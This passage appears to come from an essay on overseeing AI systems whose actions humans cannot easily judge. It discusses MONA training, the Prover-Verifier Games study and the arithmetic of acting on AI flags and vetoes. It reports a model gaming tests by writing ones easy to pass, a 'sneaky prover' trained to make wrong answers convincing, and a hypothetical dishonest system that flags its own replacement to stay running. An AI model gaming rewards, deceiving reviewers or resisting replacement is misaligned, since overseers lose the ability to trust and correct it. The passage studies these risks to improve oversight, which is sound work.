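The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer rather than from training on results. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such a system has no incentive to learn opaque strategies, because they earn no extra approval and probably take some effort to carry out. The method doesn't stop the system from fooling the overseer with a single step, but they consider that easier to deal with than a trick spread over many steps.

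In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it received a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, success in the second step brought no reward for the first, so the model didn't learn to do this. It earned less measured reward because it wasn't rewarded for cheating, but its programs were more often correct.

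We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how much performance is lost in a task where good moves look bad. If Redmond had overseen a Go engine trained this way, the training would not have rewarded Move 37. The engine might still have become stronger than Redmond, since recognising a good move is easier than finding one, but it would not have learned the good moves he couldn't recognise. Researchers could measure a similar loss by letting a professional strike out every KataGo move that makes no sense to them, having KataGo play the best remaining move, and measuring how many Elo points it loses. If Wu is right that smooth positions often have several moves of about equal value, the loss might be smaller than the skill gap suggests.

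Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured a drawback of making solutions easier to check. They trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The larger model earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played the "helpful prover", and for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted when it played the "sneaky prover". The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

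People with little time to check the solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work as training went on, although only the small model had taken part in the training. But with the restriction, the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as when the researchers rewarded correct answers alone. The same procedure also made the sneaky prover's wrong solutions more convincing, and people became worse at spotting the errors in them. And the researchers needed to know the right answers to train the verifier, which is easy in school mathematics but often impossible where a reviewer most needs help.

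### What a flag is worth without a reason

Even without any of these safeguards, a reviewer who knows a flag's error rates can learn a lot from it. Suppose 2% of proposed actions are harmful, and a system flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 actions, 200 are harmful, and the system flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. So 180 of the 670 flagged actions, or 27%, are harmful.

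Suppose the system explains its flags, and reviewers find the explanation convincing 80% of the time when the flag is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. They are then convinced in 144 of the 180 harmful cases and 294 of the 490 harmless ones. A convincing explanation raises the probability of harm to 144/438, or 33%.

To turn a probability into a decision, let p be the chance that the action is harmful, H the harm it would then do, and B the benefit if it is harmless. Both are relative to not acting. Rejecting is right if pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

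H/B > (1 − p)/p.

| What the reviewer has seen | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Chance of harm | Reject if harm exceeds benefit by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 20 | 9,310 | 0.2% | 466 |
| Flag only | 180 | 490 | 27% | 2.7 |
| Flag and convincing explanation | 144 | 294 | 33% | 2.0 |
| Flag and unconvincing explanation | 36 | 196 | 16% | 5.4 |

The explanation affects the decision only when the harm is between about 2.0 and 5.4 times the benefit. The reviewer should reject every flagged action if the harm is ten times the benefit, and approve every one if the harm and benefit are equal, regardless of whether the explanation is convincing.

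An explanation that convinces people equally often whether the flag is right or wrong leaves the probability at 27%. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a single adviser was about equally convincing to the model judges whether it was right or wrong. An organisation could test its own reviewers by showing them explanations from old cases with known outcomes. Without such a test, a reviewer who feels convinced can't know whether that feeling is evidence that the flag is right.

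### Why a veto asks for less than approval

If the harm would be 20 times as large as the benefit, the reviewer should reject a flagged action without reading anything, because 20 is far above the threshold of 2.7. They need to know roughly how reliable the flags are and how bad the harm would be, but not why the system flagged this action. Even if these estimates are quite wrong, the reviewer should still reject the action unless the true chance of harm is below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

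To approve the action despite the flag, the reviewer needs evidence that lowers the chance of harm from 27% to below 5%. That evidence would have to be at least 7.3 times as likely to appear when the action is harmless as when it is harmful. Finding the explanation unconvincing is much weaker evidence, because it happens with 40% of wrong flags and 20% of right ones, a factor of only 2. A trial run that exposed 95% of harmful actions and passed every harmless one would be enough, because passing it would lower the chance of harm to 1.8%.

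The required evidence grows in proportion to the stakes. If the harm were 200 times the benefit, the evidence would have to be ten times as strong, and the trial run would no longer be enough. A reviewer who overrules a flag because the explanation seems weak is therefore most likely to be wrong when the possible harm is greatest.

Vetoes also block harmless actions, which made up 490 of the 670 rejected in the example. If each lost benefit counts as 1 and each harm as 20, the reviewer gives up 490 in benefits to avoid 3,600 in harm from the other 180 actions, so the policy is still a good one. It would be a bad one if each harm were only twice the benefit, because the vetoes would then avoid only 360 in harm.

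The asymmetry also holds only if doing nothing is fairly safe. If a patient will probably die without a drug, its benefit may outweigh the harm it could do, and the doctor needs strong evidence to withhold it. A veto also isn't safe just because a machine recommends it. A dishonest system could flag the update that would replace it, and a reviewer who always obeyed flags would keep the old system running.

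### Single decisions that nobody can take back

Suppose an AI much better at ecology than any person recommends releasing an insect engineered to spread a gene through a wild population. A proof checker can't help, because nobody can state exactly what would count as acceptable damage to an ecosystem. Reviewers have no useful track record to consult, since few people have done anything similar and the effects may take decades to appear. Researchers can test the insects in cages, but cages leave out most of the species the insects would meet outside, and nobody can recall the insects once they are released. Ecologists might understand every step of the plan and still fail to foresee its effects.

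The calculation above also breaks down, because the reviewer has no error rates to put into it. If the chance of serious harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the harm-to-benefit ratio above which the reviewer should reject the plan could be anywhere from 999 down to 9. For a harm 100 times the benefit, the reviewer should approve if the chance is 0.1% but reject if it is 10%. The absence of a flag may not be enough to justify approval either. In the worked example, where the error rates were known, an unflagged action still wasn't safe enough to approve if its harm was more than 466 times its benefit.

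The outcome would not necessarily show who was right, either. Ten years after the release, there might be less disease and fewer birds, and ecologists might disagree about whether the insects had caused either change. Move 37 was easier to judge afterwards because stronger engines could check it.

If waiting would do little harm, the reviewer can refuse and ask for a plan with smaller steps. Releasing the insects on a remote island first, for example, would help only if they stayed there. If the plan can't be split into steps and delay is also dangerous, the reviewer has little to rely on except the system's explanation and whatever parts of it they can check.
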